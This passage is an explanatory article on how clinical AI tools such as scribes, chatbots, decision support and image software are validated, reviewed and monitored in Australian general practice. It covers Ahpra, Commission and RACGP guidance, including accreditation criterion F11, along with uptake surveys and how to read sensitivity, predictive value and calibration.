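# Validating clinical AI and reviewing its outputs in Australian general practice

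## What are clinical AI validation and clinician review in Australian general practice?

Developers, researchers and health services validate a clinical AI tool by gathering evidence, before and during use, that it performs its stated task well enough in the patients and setting where clinicians use it. In clinician review, a clinician checks an individual AI output, and can correct or reject it, before anyone acts on it. Australian general practitioners (GPs) depend on both because AI software now drafts consultation notes, answers clinical questions, flags risks and reads scans. A third safeguard, monitoring, involves repeatedly measuring a tool's performance once it is in use to detect drift, which is a change in performance over time because patients, practice or the software have changed.

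In a hypothetical but ordinary consultation, a 58-year-old woman comes in for a blood pressure check and mentions that she stopped taking perindopril a month ago because it made her cough. The GP's AI scribe, software that records a consultation and drafts the clinical note, writes "takes perindopril daily". Her blood pressure is 158/94. The practice also has clinical decision support, software that gives clinicians patient-specific alerts, risk estimates or recommendations. It uses the draft note, which shows high blood pressure on one drug, and suggests adding a second. If the GP accepts both outputs, the patient is prescribed a second drug when she isn't taking the first, and the next doctor will see a record that wrongly lists her as taking perindopril.

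Validation should have taken place long before this consultation, with someone measuring how often the scribe gets medicines wrong and whether the treatment suggestions suit patients like this one. Review happens in the minute before the GP saves the note, when she remembers the cough, fixes the medication line and dismisses the suggestion. Monitoring happens over the following months. If the practice or the vendor counts corrections of this kind, and the count rises after a software update, somebody can investigate.

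The decision-support tool in this story worked as designed, but its input was wrong. Two tools can fail when used together even if each has passed its own tests.

### Why one safeguard cannot stand in for another

Validation measures how often a clinical AI tool is correct. If an AI scribe records medicines correctly in 98 notes out of 100, a GP signing a note still does not know whether it is one of the other two. That rate also applies only to the version tested. Scott, Reddy and colleagues (2025) point out in their literature review, *Using generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, that updates can change how a generative tool behaves and that vendors may not announce them. A single evaluation therefore becomes outdated. They call for local testing on local data even for tools that already have regulatory approval.

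Review is also limited by the clinician's attention. Dr Rob Hosking, who chairs the technology committee of the Royal Australian College of General Practitioners (RACGP), told Wisbey (2025), in *GPs’ AI scribe use doubles in one year*, that "you must check every time" because scribes make errors. He also conceded that a doctor in a hurry is tempted to "just hit import". The broader problem is what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's output over one's own judgement or over contrary evidence. Dr Sean Stevens, who chairs the RACGP's digital health group, told newsGP, the college's news site, that doctors should check recommendations particularly when they differ from what the doctor would have done. This advice is sensible, but it means that a wrong recommendation gets the least scrutiny when it matches the doctor's own first guess.

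Some errors are also invisible to a reviewer. If the draft leaves out a symptom, nothing on the screen prompts the GP to notice. And a GP who corrects a wrong dose has no way of knowing whether forty colleagues corrected the same mistake that week.

Monitoring could reveal the forty, though too late for any patient whose doctor missed the error. It also depends on the other two safeguards, since validation supplies the baseline and review supplies much of the data. Scott and colleagues suggest counting the corrections that people make to AI-drafted documents. This is cheap and practical, but if GPs stop correcting notes because they have stopped reading them, the measure will appear to improve while the notes get worse.

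Four national bodies shape how these safeguards work in Australia. The RACGP is the GPs' professional college, and RACGP (2024) lists setting standards for general practice first among its tasks. The Australian Health Practitioner Regulation Agency (Ahpra) registers doctors and other health practitioners, working with the national boards that set their professional standards. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care develops national standards and guidance for safe care. The Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) regulates medicines and medical devices, and TGA (2026) says this covers software, including AI, that meets the legal definition of a medical device.

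### The four kinds of tool

AI scribes are the most familiar clinical AI tools. The RACGP's fact sheet *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes*, last updated in October 2025, defines them broadly as tools that can automate parts of clinical documentation. Primary Health Tasmania (2026), which supports practices in that state, repeats the college's warning to review drafts for false positives and false negatives. In a clinical note, these are statements that nobody made and statements that were left out. GPs check the draft mainly against their memory of the conversation, which is freshest in the first few minutes afterwards.

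Conversational AI is a chatbot, built on a general or medical large language model, that answers typed or spoken questions. *RACGP releases new AI guidance* (Tsirtsakis, 2025) lists uses ranging from translating and drafting letters to preparing lists of possible diagnoses. In that article, Hosking worries about answers that sound authoritative but are vague, misleading or wrong. According to Hoffman's *Should GPs be using ChatGPT in clinic?*, the RACGP also thinks these tools do best on straightforward clinical tasks and may leave out caveats where medicine itself is unsettled. That is unfortunate, because unsettled questions are the ones a GP is most likely to look up. Stevens told Hoffman that he finds a list of possible diagnoses acceptable, since a doctor can discard the ridiculous ones and might find a rare condition worth considering, but he was much warier of treatment plans.

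Clinical decision support is older than AI scribes, and its simplest form is the pop-up that warns of a drug interaction. The two have become hard to distinguish. The TGA does not treat a scribe as a medical device if it only transcribes and translates a conversation into a written record. Yet users told the agency that scribes frequently propose diagnoses or treatments the clinician had not stated, newsGP reported. When the TGA later examined the 12 most widely used scribes in Australia, it judged that eight had functions likely to make them medical devices and that only two were unlikely to be devices, according to Information Age's *AI medical scribes could face Australian regulatory hurdle*. Vendors are adding more decision support. Heidi, a large Australian scribe company, has announced an add-on that analyses the consultation summary and makes recommendations, according to The Medical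 Republic's *How many GPs are actually using AI scribes?* (2026).

So a GP who thinks she bought a scribe may be using decision support, which needs different checks. She can compare a note with what she heard, but to judge a recommendation she needs clinical guidelines, the patient's history and some idea of where the recommendation came from.

Image interpretation software reads X-rays, scans and photographs. Auld (2026), in *AI in health care*, mentions algorithms that read the imaging a GP has ordered, so a GP can encounter this kind of AI without choosing it. In these cases, the radiologist reviews the output. The GP receives a finished report and may be unable to tell which parts started with software.

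### How the software fails

The same product can contain several kinds of software, which go wrong in different ways. In the oldest kind, programmers write the logic themselves. The suggestion in the invented consultation could come from a rule that suggests another drug when a patient on one blood pressure drug reads above target. Such a tool fails when the rule is out of date, when the input is wrong, or when the programmers didn't anticipate that kind of patient. It fails the same way every time, and someone who reads the rule can usually find the fault.

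Machine learning replaces written rules with patterns that software extracts from past cases. The RACGP's April 2024 position statement, *Artificial intelligence in primary care*, names the main hazards as inadequate or unrepresentative training data and use in the wrong setting. The college also describes the "black box" problem, where people struggle to work out how the system reached its result. A risk score of 12% looks the same whether or not the tool has ever processed data from patients like the one being assessed. The reviewer cannot retrace the calculation, so she needs her own grounds for agreeing or disagreeing with the result.

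The statement adds that a learning device might comply with standards one day and not the next. This applies to tools that keep learning after release or that vendors update often. A frozen model stays the same, although the patients and clinic around it may change.

Generative AI, the technology behind chatbots and most current scribes, produces new text. Its characteristic failure is hallucination, which is incorrect but convincing content. The invented perindopril line is a small example, and it would read as smoothly as a true sentence. Scott and colleagues add that these tools may answer the same question differently at different times, and that good performance on one task does not carry over to another that looks similar. A test of how well a scribe summarises consultations is therefore weak evidence of how well it drafts referral letters.

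The review's literature search ended in August 2024, and models have improved a great deal since then, so it is a poor guide to how often today's tools make mistakes. The points about variable answers and unannounced updates remain more relevant because they concern how vendors build and release these products.

### What is particular to general practice

GPs have little time to validate AI tools or review their outputs. The average consultation lasts 19.7 minutes, according to newsGP's report on the RACGP's annual survey of the profession, an increase of 11% since 2022 (RACGP, 2025). In that time the GP must take a history, examine the patient, make a decision and explain it, and now also get the patient's consent to the software and check what it produced. Around 68% of GPs in the same survey named the growing complexity of patients' problems as the profession's greatest challenge, which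 suggests that the extra time is already taken up. The RACGP accepts that thorough checking can cancel out the time that a conversational tool saves.

GPs also see patients before other clinicians have sorted them. Someone who sees a cardiologist about chest pain has usually seen another doctor first, while someone who tells a GP she feels tired could have anaemia, depression, a new baby or cancer. A tool developed on hospital patients is based on people whom other clinicians had already selected. The useful evidence for general practice comes from external validation, which means testing a tool on patients from different places or times than the patients used to develop it.

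Serious disease is rarer in general practice than in hospital clinics, so a smaller share of an AI tool's positive results will be correct. Suppose a tool detects 90% of people with a disease and correctly clears 90% of people without it. In a hospital clinic where 200 of every 1,000 patients have the disease, the tool flags 180 of them, along with 80 people who do not have it. About 69% of its positive results are correct. In general practice, where 10 of every 1,000 patients might have the disease, the tool flags 9 of them and 99 people without it, even if it works equally well there. Its positive predictive value, the share of its positive results that are correct, drops to about 8%. The GP sees eleven false alarms for each correct result, and a doctor who gets used to dismissing false alarms may well dismiss a correct result too.

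Finally, most practices are small businesses with no dedicated data or software staff, whom the local testing that Scott and colleagues call for would require. They acknowledge that even some health services lack the capacity, and they propose specialist clinical AI units that could test tools on behalf of others. A practice with five doctors and a part-time manager has no such unit. The TGA's notice on digital scribes, the regulators' term for AI scribes, still draws attention to the need to review software updates that could change how a product functions. In a survey reported by The Medical Republic, only 25% of GPs said that their practice had an AI governance policy. With so little formal testing or monitoring, practices rely more on the individual GP's review than a large hospital would.

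### How many GPs use these tools

According to the most quoted figures, scribe use among Australian GPs rose from 22% in August 2024 to 40% in November 2025. Both figures come from polls on the RACGP's news site. *How do patients feel about doctors using AI in consults?* (Wisbey, 2025) reports that the first poll had 1,170 respondents; Wisbey's report of the second gives no sample size. The poll asked whether respondents were currently using AI scribes "in your general practice", so a GP could fairly have answered yes if only a colleague was trialling one.

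A newer survey, from May 2026, produced a lower figure. Healthed, a medical education company, and The Medical Republic asked 1,535 GPs whether they used an AI scribe for consulting, and 18.7% said they did. The Medical Republic attributes most of the gap to question wording and concludes that routine personal use is closer to 20% than to 40%. That interpretation is persuasive, though neither survey appears to have used a random sample. Auld still used the higher figure in August 2026, and so did Howden (2026) in *AI tools for doctors*.

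Growth is harder to establish. The Medical Republic's *GP AI scribe use more than doubles in four months* covered an earlier Healthed survey that put regular use at 8.24% in October 2024, so use had slightly more than doubled when it reached 18.7%. The Medical Republic now says use has probably more than tripled, arguing that the 2024 question was loosely worded and inflated the count. But its own report at the time described the 8.24% as GPs who regularly used scribes in their consultations. That description is not loose, so doubling is the safer claim. Surveys by Avant, a medical indemnity insurer whose members include many doctors outside general practice, also show growth over a shorter period.

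| Reported by | Survey date | Respondents | What the figure counts | Share using a scribe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisbey | August 2024 | 1,170 poll respondents | Use "in your general practice" | 22% |
| Wisbey | November 2025 | No figure given | Use "in your general practice" | 40% |
| The Medical Republic | October 2024 | Nearly 1,000 GPs | Regular use in consultations | 8.24% |
| The Medical Republic | May 2026 | 1,535 GPs | Personal use for consulting | 18.7% |
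| Avant | August 2024 | Avant members | Use of AI scribes | 11% |
| Avant | February 2025 | Avant members | Use of AI scribes | 19% |

Fewer GPs use chatbots. Hoffman reported that in a Healthed survey of 1,710 GPs, conducted no earlier than July 2025, 5% regularly used a large language model in their clinical practice, 11% did so occasionally, and another 36% were considering it. The Commonwealth Fund, an American health policy foundation, surveyed 10,895 primary care physicians in ten countries, including Australia, between March and September 2025. Zhang (2026), in *How AI is Helping with Physician Paperwork*, reported that New Zealand had the highest share using AI in some capacity (55%), followed by Canada (46%). Australia's share was therefore no higher than 46%, which gives a rough ceiling for AI use of every kind.

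GPs who adopt a scribe tend to use it heavily. In the May 2026 survey, 37.3% of users used one in at least 80% of their consultations, and another 18.3% used one in 60% to 80%. A GP who sees patients for seven hours a day, at 20 minutes each, and uses a scribe for 80% of them has about 17 drafts to check each day.

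## What does Australian guidance require of GPs and their practices?

GPs have several Australian texts to follow, and some are more binding than others. Ahpra's guidance is based on codes of conduct that bind every registered doctor. The RACGP's *Standards for general practices* apply to practices that choose to seek accreditation, an outside assessment of their safety and quality systems. The Commission on Safety and Quality and the RACGP also publish advice, which is not binding by itself. Privacy law, the laws on recording conversations and the rules on medical devices apply regardless of these texts.

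All of them expect a clinician to check what an AI tool produces. They give much less detail on what a check involves.

### Ahpra and the codes of conduct

Ahpra's *Meeting your professional obligations when using Artificial Intelligence in healthcare* explains how the national boards' existing codes apply when a practitioner uses AI, and creates no new duties. The Nursing and Midwifery Board of Australia's *Applying your code of conduct to evolving technologies* (2024) describes the principles in the same way, so they also apply to practice nurses who use AI. Doctors must follow their code even if their practice has chosen not to be accredited.

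The central principle is that practitioners remain responsible for safe care whatever technology they use. They must apply human judgement to any AI output, and TGA approval of a tool does not reduce that duty. A GP who uses a scribe is responsible for checking that the record is accurate and relevant. Relevance is easy to overlook, but an accurate note can still obscure the reason for the visit with unrelated detail, such as an account of the patient's holiday.

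Ahpra also wants the user or the organisation to test every tool before clinical use to make sure it is fit for purpose, but does not describe a test.

Ahpra sets a modest minimum for how well practitioners should understand an AI tool. They should read the product information, including how the developer trained the tool, which populations it tested the tool on, what the tool is for and where not to use it. They should also know where patient data goes and whether the developer uses it for retraining. Many GPs may find even this difficult. In July 2025, Tsirtsakis reported that at least 80% of GPs considered themselves not very, or not at all, familiar with specific AI tools.

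The remaining principles cover transparency, consent, and ethical and legal duties. These duties include understanding how data and algorithms can be biased, and asking the indemnity insurer whether its policy covers the tool.

On a page with a review date of 22 August 2024, Ahpra advises practitioners that scribes usually fall outside the definition of a medical device. This no longer matches the TGA's view of the most widely used scribes. Ahpra also suggests asking the vendor or searching the Australian Register of Therapeutic Goods (ARTG), which is safer. Suppliers must include a medical device in the ARTG before supplying it, unless it is exempt or excluded.

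### The Commission's guide for clinicians

The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *AI Clinical Use Guide* (Version 1.0, August 2025) is more practical. It advises individual clinicians on what to do before, during and after their use of a tool, in that order.

Before using a tool, clinicians should review the published evidence, any instructions for use and the developer's information on accuracy and safety. They should also ask what data the developer trained the tool on and make sure it suits the local population. The Commission accepts that the evidence may be limited or missing. In that case, it tells clinicians to weigh the possible harms and benefits with the patient.

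The Commission tells clinicians, including sole traders and those in small practices, to use only tools that their organisation has authorised or supplied. A GP who uses a free chatbot on her own phone is therefore not following the guide unless the practice has approved it. Clinicians should also confirm that patient information stays in Australia. Privacy law allows overseas storage if the protections are equivalent, but the Commission concedes that clinicians usually have no practical way to judge this.

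Clinicians should always review an AI tool's outputs "in a timely manner", ideally during the consultation or as it ends. If the output is a draft, they should correct any errors and save the version they have authorised. If it is an alert, they should decide whether to act on it and record what they did. Of the Australian texts, this guidance comes closest to a procedure for clinician review.

The Commission also warns about automation bias, which includes commission errors, in which a clinician acts on a wrong recommendation, and omission errors, in which a clinician fails to act because the AI missed something. To counter this, it says clinicians "must always critically evaluate AI outputs", but it does not explain how that differs from ordinary reading. Elsewhere it advises them to investigate when an output contradicts their intuition, which has the same gap as the similar advice from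 Stevens.

After using a tool, clinicians should label records that AI helped to create and hold them to the same standard as records written by hand. If they find a risk, a near miss or actual harm, they should escalate it immediately within the organisation and contact the patient. The Commission also asks them to watch for updates that expand what a tool does. For example, a scribe that starts adding recommended tests to its summaries has become a medical device. A small practice can discuss such changes at an ordinary management meeting.

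### The RACGP's advice on scribes and chatbots

The RACGP issued its first guidance on scribes in August 2024 (Wisbey, 2024, *Are AI scribes risking patient safety*). It said in a media release at the time that scribes "cannot replace the work GPs do to prepare clinical documentation". In its current fact sheet, the RACGP tells practices to consult a lawyer or their medical defence organisation about privacy, security and contracts.

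The RACGP's *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes and data quality* warns more specifically that most scribes deliver only free text and rarely fill in the structured fields where clinical software stores blood pressure readings, allergies and adverse reactions. Decision support depends on structured data, which can be incomplete even when the note is accurate. For example, the GP of the woman who stopped perindopril because of a cough might correct the scribe's sentence but leave the medicines list and the adverse reactions field unchanged. Software that reads those fields would still treat her as taking the drug.

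The college's resource on conversational AI, published in July 2025, is intended to help GPs weigh advantages against disadvantages, so it serves as advice on whether and when to use a chatbot. AGPAL, which assesses practices for accreditation, summarised the college's AI advice for its clients. According to that summary, practices should tell patients how they use AI, cover it in their privacy policy, and follow privacy law and professional standards.

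### What criterion F11 requires

The rules for practices are newer. The RACGP's *Standards for general practices*, 6th edition (2026), includes a set of criteria on AI, F11. F11.A covers safe use and F11.B covers evaluation. The RACGP's *Mapping of the Standards for general practices* shows no direct equivalent for either in the 5th edition. Both apply only to practices that use AI. Eastern Melbourne PHN, one of the regional bodies that support general practice, says in its notice *RACGP releases Standards for general practices, 6th edition* (2026) that nobody has to adopt AI.

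Under F11.A, a practice must have processes for clinicians to obtain and document informed consent "when aspects of care will be delivered using AI". It must also facilitate de-identification (removing details that reveal who the patient is) when it uses AI tools that process patient data. Identified data may go into a tool only if the use is clinically necessary, explicitly authorised, and supported by documented governance and consent processes.

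These data rules are easier to follow with a chatbot than with a scribe. A GP can ask a chatbot about a 58-year-old woman who takes perindopril and has a cough without giving her name. A scribe captures the whole conversation, in which the patient may mention her name, her employer and her daughter's illness. A practice that uses a scribe will usually need the exception for identified data, but F11 does not define "clinically necessary", the condition for that exception. On a strict reading, few scribes would qualify, because the GP could type the note instead. However, the college lists scribes among the AI tools it expects practices to use, so it is unlikely to have meant to exclude them. Accrediting agencies will have to settle on a workable interpretation.

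F11.A also requires the practice to discuss AI with its team to identify practical problems and training needs. The practice must establish governance processes that cover accountability and compliance with the law. Clinical team members are accountable for the care decisions that AI tools support, but legal liability for harm is a separate matter.

Only one item concerns review directly. It requires that the practice "documents processes that support clinical oversight of AI outputs", but not that it record individual checks. The RACGP goes further in its own summary in *Artificial intelligence and the sixth edition Standards*, where it asks practices to "always maintain clinical oversight". A practice could therefore meet the criterion with a written policy but fall short of the summary if its staff don't always follow that policy.

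F11.B requires a practice to have a process for assessing and evaluating the use of AI before introducing it, including how to reduce the risks. Afterwards, the practice must have processes for monitoring, review and quality improvement to ensure that the tools deliver safe, high-quality care. This resembles validation followed by monitoring, but the criterion does not oblige a practice to measure a tool's performance in its own patients before adopting it. Reading the vendor's documents and discussing the risks might be enough.

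### What the explanatory text adds

A practice seeking accreditation must meet every criterion in the Standards except those labelled aspirational, and neither part of F11 has that label. Beneath the criteria, the RACGP provides guidance on how to meet them and explains that "could" marks an optional example. But the guidance on F11 also contains many statements about what practices "need to" do, and these go further than the criteria.

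| Subject | Criterion | Guidance: "need to" | Guidance: "could" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Have processes to obtain and document it | Tell patients they can withdraw; provide a way to opt out | None listed |
| Clinical oversight | Document processes that support it | Let practitioners review and override outputs | None listed |
| Challenges to an output | Not mentioned | Give patients and staff a timely way to question it, and information on how the system works | None listed |
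| Assessment before use | Have a process that includes risk mitigation | Confirm privacy compliance and any required ARTG entry; assess risks to vulnerable groups | Check whether training data reflects the practice's patients |
| Monitoring | Have processes for monitoring, review and quality improvement | Evaluate performance regularly against clinical standards | Audit for missed diagnoses and over-diagnosis; track complaints; review updates |

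The college does not say what happens to a practice that meets the criterion but neglects a "need to" statement. AGPAL's *The RACGP Standards 6th edition released* says the new edition separates requirements from guidance more clearly. That is fair for the optional examples, but the status of the "need to" statements is less clear. An assessor would probably insist on the power to override an output, since oversight means little without it. Clinical autonomy is also a separate criterion, F6.A, which the college carried over from the 5th edition.

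A way for patients to challenge an output is further from the wording of F11.A. With a "black box" tool, a practice manager may also find it hard to supply the information that the guidance attaches to such challenges, because the vendor has no explanation to give.

Audits are optional, although they are the most direct way to find errors that a reviewing GP let through. Under F11, a practice "could" run checks after a software update. But the guidance on F10, the neighbouring criterion for digital health technologies, lists regular testing of all hardware and software, and testing after any update, among the things a practice "needs to ensure". A scribe arguably falls under both criteria, since the college defines digital health technologies to include those that enhance in-person care.

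Under the guidance, practices also need to assess whether a tool puts older people, people with disabilities or people from different cultural and language backgrounds at greater risk. When AI processes the data of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander patients, practices need to be mindful of Indigenous data sovereignty, the right of those communities to control data about them. Vendor contracts need to address data handling, consent and accountability, and the practice stays responsible for safe use whoever built the tool. The college's suggested questions about a tool include whether clinicians can review and confirm its outputs before use.

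### Consent to the use of AI

The texts all require the patient's consent to the use of a scribe, but the details differ. Ahpra expects informed consent when a tool needs the patient's personal data, as scribes generally do, and says practitioners should "ideally" note the response in the record. F11.A requires consent to be documented. Under the RACGP's advice on data quality, the GP must seek consent at the beginning of the consultation. *Is AI A-OK*, a 2025 article on medicolegal issues in the *Australian Journal of General Practice*, calls for consent before each use. Under either of these last two, consent given once on a new-patient form would not be enough.

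*Why AI scribes still need human oversight*, a notice from the Health Professional Councils Authority, which supports the professional councils in New South Wales, adds that consent to a scribe differs from consent to a procedure and needs its own documentation. Ahpra warns that a practitioner who records a private conversation without consent may commit a crime, and it wants transcription software to include an explicit consent step before transcription starts.

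How much a GP should explain to patients depends on the tool. Ahpra does not expect practitioners to give technical detail about software that helps interpret an image, but those who use a tool to record consultations should explain more fully how it collects and uses personal information. The Commission says there is no single approach to consent and largely leaves the method to each organisation. It lists what clinicians should be ready to explain, including why they use the tool, its limitations, and how the organisation monitors it.

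That list also includes the fact that the clinician reviews the outputs and remains responsible for the final record. If a GP tells the patient this and then imports the draft unread, the GP has skipped a review that was part of what the patient agreed to.

The RACGP's guidance also gives patients the right to withdraw consent at any time. The practice then needs to record the withdrawal, stop using AI in that patient's care unless it is clinically necessary and re-authorised, and offer care that does not rely on AI where feasible. This is simple for an AI scribe, because the GP can type the note instead, but harder when the AI is built into software that the whole practice uses.

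### When assessors will apply F11

The RACGP released the 6th edition of its accreditation standards on 26 August 2026. AusDoc's *Revealed* counted 86 mandatory criteria and three aspirational ones, and Hoffman's *New mandatory criteria for AI use laid out in updated accreditation standards* also described the AI rules as mandatory. But the RACGP describes the accreditation scheme as voluntary, and the scheme does not yet use the new edition.

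In September 2026, assessors were still using the 5th edition of the Standards. In *RACGP Standards for general practices (the Standards) 6th edition*, the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care promises information about the changeover "in due course" and encourages practices to start implementing the new requirements. AGPAL told its clients they did not need to make immediate changes. Busy practices will probably prefer AGPAL's message, but the two are compatible because the Commission treats implementation as separate from assessment.

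While the college was consulting on the draft, AGPAL reported that practices could choose either edition for the first 12 months after publication, which was then planned for early 2026. If the 12 months run from the actual release, the 6th edition would become compulsory for practices seeking accreditation from late August 2027, but the Commission has not confirmed this plan. The wording of F11 could also change before then, because the college acknowledges that it may update the AI criterion as national regulation develops, according to The Medical Republic's *The new accreditation checklist*.

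Until the changeover, an assessor has no AI criterion to apply. But the 5th edition covers privacy, health records and clinical autonomy, so an assessor could ask where a scribe sends its recordings or whether the notes are adequate.

Assessments of practices may also change. Assessors currently make an announced visit at the start of each accreditation cycle, according to the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *NGPA Scheme Public consultation report Potential changes to general practice accreditation* (2026). The Commission consulted on a longer cycle with at least one review midway, and on assessments at short notice. On an announced visit, an assessor can read the oversight policy and interview staff, but cannot see how carefully a GP reads her notes when she is running late. A midway review would at least give practices a reason to recheck software that may have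 changed several times since the first visit.

### What the texts leave open

Suppose a practice trials an AI scribe, checks 50 notes and finds three with a wrong medicine or dose. Ahpra expects the practice to have tested the tool, and F11.B will require a process for assessing it. None of the texts sets an accuracy threshold, so the practice must decide for itself whether three in 50 is acceptable. Because the sample is small, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 1% and 17%.

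The Commission prefers that GPs review outputs during or at the end of the consultation, but no text sets a method or minimum duration for review either. A GP who compares each line of a draft with what she remembers and one who glances at it for five seconds could both honestly report that they had reviewed it.

No text requires a record that review took place, either. The Commission's label shows that AI helped write a note, and the name on the note shows who saved it, but neither shows that anyone read it. The Commission wants clinicians to record what they did about an alert, which is better evidence, but it doesn't ask for a similar record when a GP accepts a draft note without changes. A practice that wants to know how often its doctors catch mistakes will have to collect that information on its own initiative.

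The RACGP's *Introducing the sixth edition Standards for general practices* explains this flexibility by saying that the edition focuses on outcomes so that practices can choose systems "that work in their own context". The Standards also argue that this gives teams more ownership of their processes and makes them more likely to follow them. This argument applies well to AI. A solo GP with one scribe does not need the same arrangements as a clinic with 20 doctors and several tools, and an accuracy threshold for consultation notes would be useless for software that reads skin photographs. The Commission warns that evidence of safety and efficacy can lag behind the adoption of AI, so there may also be too little evidence to set a threshold yet.

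The argument would be stronger if F11 specified an outcome that a practice could measure, but most of its items describe processes, and "safe, high-quality care" is too broad to measure. The college sets more exact requirements elsewhere in the same edition. For example, practices must review their strategic plan every two years and have a process for resolving ethical issues within three months. Separate criteria on test performance, quality control and external quality assurance apply to practices that seek accreditation for point-of-care testing (running tests on site instead of sending samples to a laboratory). F11 has no equivalent criteria for an AI tool that interprets the results.

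## How is a clinical AI tool shown to work?

Under Australian guidance, practices should assess their AI tools, but the guidance doesn't describe the evidence a tool should have. Researchers usually build that evidence in stages. They test the software on data from the place that developed it, then on data from patients elsewhere, then during normal care without showing clinicians its output. Next they study clinicians using it and, ideally, run a trial that measures patient outcomes. Once the tool is in use, someone has to keep checking its performance. Few products go through every stage, so a practice weighing up a vendor's claims should find out which stage of testing supports them.

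### What the performance figures mean

A tool's sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom it flags, and its specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it clears. To calculate either, researchers need to know who has the condition, usually from a more reliable test such as a biopsy. When an alert appears, a GP knows the tool's result but not the diagnosis, so she needs the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged people who have the condition.

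Many tools produce a score, and the developer chooses the cut-off at which a score becomes an alert. A lower cut-off catches more disease but raises more false alarms. Researchers judge the score itself using the area under the curve (AUC) or the closely related C-statistic. Both measure how often a person who has the condition, or later develops it, scores higher than a person who doesn't. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect.

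Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed rates. If a well-calibrated equation gives 200 patients a five-year risk of 10%, about 20 of them will have a heart attack, stroke or similar event within five years. An equation can have a good AUC and still be poorly calibrated. If a programming error doubled every predicted risk, the patients would stay in the same order and the AUC would not change, but far more of them would exceed the treatment threshold. A GP who uses a risk threshold to decide when to prescribe therefore needs to know about the equation's calibration as well as its AUC.

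Overall accuracy, the share of all results that are correct, is a poor measure for a rare disease. If one patient in 100 has the disease, software that reports that nobody has it is 99% accurate but misses every case.

### Why hospital results do not carry over to general practice

The table below adds a middle case to the earlier comparison between a hospital clinic and general practice. The imaginary tool again has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

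| People with the disease, per 1,000 | Correct flags | False alarms | Missed cases | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (20%) | 180 | 80 | 20 | 69% |
| 50 (5%) | 45 | 95 | 5 | 32% |
| 10 (1%) | 9 | 99 | 1 | 8.3% |

To reach 69% in the bottom row, the tool would need a specificity of about 99.6%. A negative result in that row adds little to what the GP already knew. Of the 892 people the tool clears, 891 are healthy, but 990 of the 1,000 were healthy to begin with.

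This arithmetic also assumes that sensitivity and specificity are 90% in both hospitals and general practice, which may not be true. Hospital patients tend to have more advanced disease, which is easier to detect. But hospital patients without the disease often have a condition that resembles it, which can make specificity lower than it would be among a GP's patients. No formula can correct for these differences, so the tool needs to be tested in general practice.

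Test conditions for software that assesses photographs of skin lesions can differ greatly from those in a GP's surgery. Liutkus, Kriukas and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy of a Smartphone-Based Artificial Intelligence Application*, trained a model on 59,090 images and tested it on 100 lesions with a laboratory diagnosis, of which 32 were melanomas. At that proportion, the imaginary tool in the table would have a positive predictive value of about 81%, but almost no GP sees patients among whom a third of suspicious spots are melanoma. Kränke, Tripolt-Droschl and colleagues (2023), in *New AI-algorithms on smartphones to detect skin cancer in a clinical setting*, recruited patients at a specialist referral centre in Graz, Austria, who were booked for a preventive skin examination or the removal of a lesion. This setting is closer to ordinary care, but the patients are still a hospital population.

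*Over-Detection of Melanoma-Suspect Lesions by a CE-Certified Smartphone App* (Jahn, Navarini and colleagues, 2022) compared SkinVision, an app with European device certification, with dermatologists and other software on 1,204 pigmented lesions in Switzerland. The app flagged too many lesions as possible melanomas. If a GP used it where melanoma is rarer than in this study, the same tendency would mean an even smaller share of its alarms were correct, and each false alarm could lead to an unnecessary referral or a scar.

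### From the developer's data to other people's patients

In internal testing, developers build the tool on part of their data and test it on the rest. This is quick and cheap, and it catches software that has merely memorised its training cases. But the test patients come from the same clinics as the training patients, with the same equipment and record-keeping habits. If the tool relies on some local quirk, that will raise its test score.

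External validation is a much better check. The usual example of late external validation is the Epic Sepsis Model, which American hospitals used to predict sepsis. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) reports that the model was already in wide use when external validation showed it was poor at separating patients who would develop sepsis from those who wouldn't, and at estimating their risk.

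External validation is also late for AusCVDRisk, the 2023 cardiovascular risk calculator that Australian GPs use every day, though for more defensible reasons. The calculator estimates a patient's chance of a heart attack, stroke or related event over five years. It is a conventional statistical equation, not machine learning, but it raises the same problem of moving a tool between populations. Its developers have been unusually open about its weak points.

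*Evidence supporting the choice of a new cardiovascular risk equation for Australia* (Brown, Banks and colleagues, 2023) assessed ten candidate equations against eight criteria. New Zealand's PREDICT equation met every criterion except external validation in an Australian population, which was impossible at the time because no Australian dataset held all the necessary risk factors and outcomes. The old American equation, Framingham, met that criterion because researchers had tested it in Australians, but it overestimated risk in the general population and underestimated it in Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people. A vendor can therefore truthfully say that its product has been externally validated even if it performed poorly, so a buyer still needs to ask what the results were.

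In *Development and calibration of the 2023 Australian cardiovascular disease risk prediction equations*, Paige, Banks and colleagues (2025) describe how they adapted PREDICT. They refitted it to 308,478 New Zealand primary care patients, leaving out ethnic groups whose share of the population differs between the two countries or could not be compared. The C-statistic was 0.75 for women and 0.74 for men. When they sorted patients into ten bands by predicted risk, the predictions closely matched what happened in each band. These are good results, but they come from the same patients used to build the equation.

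The team then adjusted the results for Australia. Because they had no national figures for new cases, they compared death rates from cardiovascular disease in the two countries and calculated a multiplier for each age group and sex. For a 65-year-old man the multiplier is 0.8, so a predicted risk of 14% becomes 11.2%. Australian guidelines recommend drug treatment from 10%, so he remains in the high-risk group. If his predicted risk were 12%, it would become 9.6%, and the guidelines would only advise his GP to consider treatment.

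That multiplier is accurate only if the two countries differ in new cases by the same ratio as in deaths. If Australians are more likely to survive heart attacks, the ratio of deaths will be too low and the calculator will underestimate their risk. Paige and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the equation may also underestimate risk in Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people and in people with type 2 diabetes. GPs can move a patient into a higher risk category to allow for such factors.

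Three later pieces of work bring the equation closer to Australian patients:

- Lazarevic, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution of Cardiovascular Disease Risk*, applied it to the records of 115,873 general practice patients aged 45 to 74. It put 9.7% of them at high risk, compared with 17.6% under the previous guidelines. They did not follow the patients to see who had a heart attack, so the study shows how many people would be offered treatment and not whether the equation picked the right ones.
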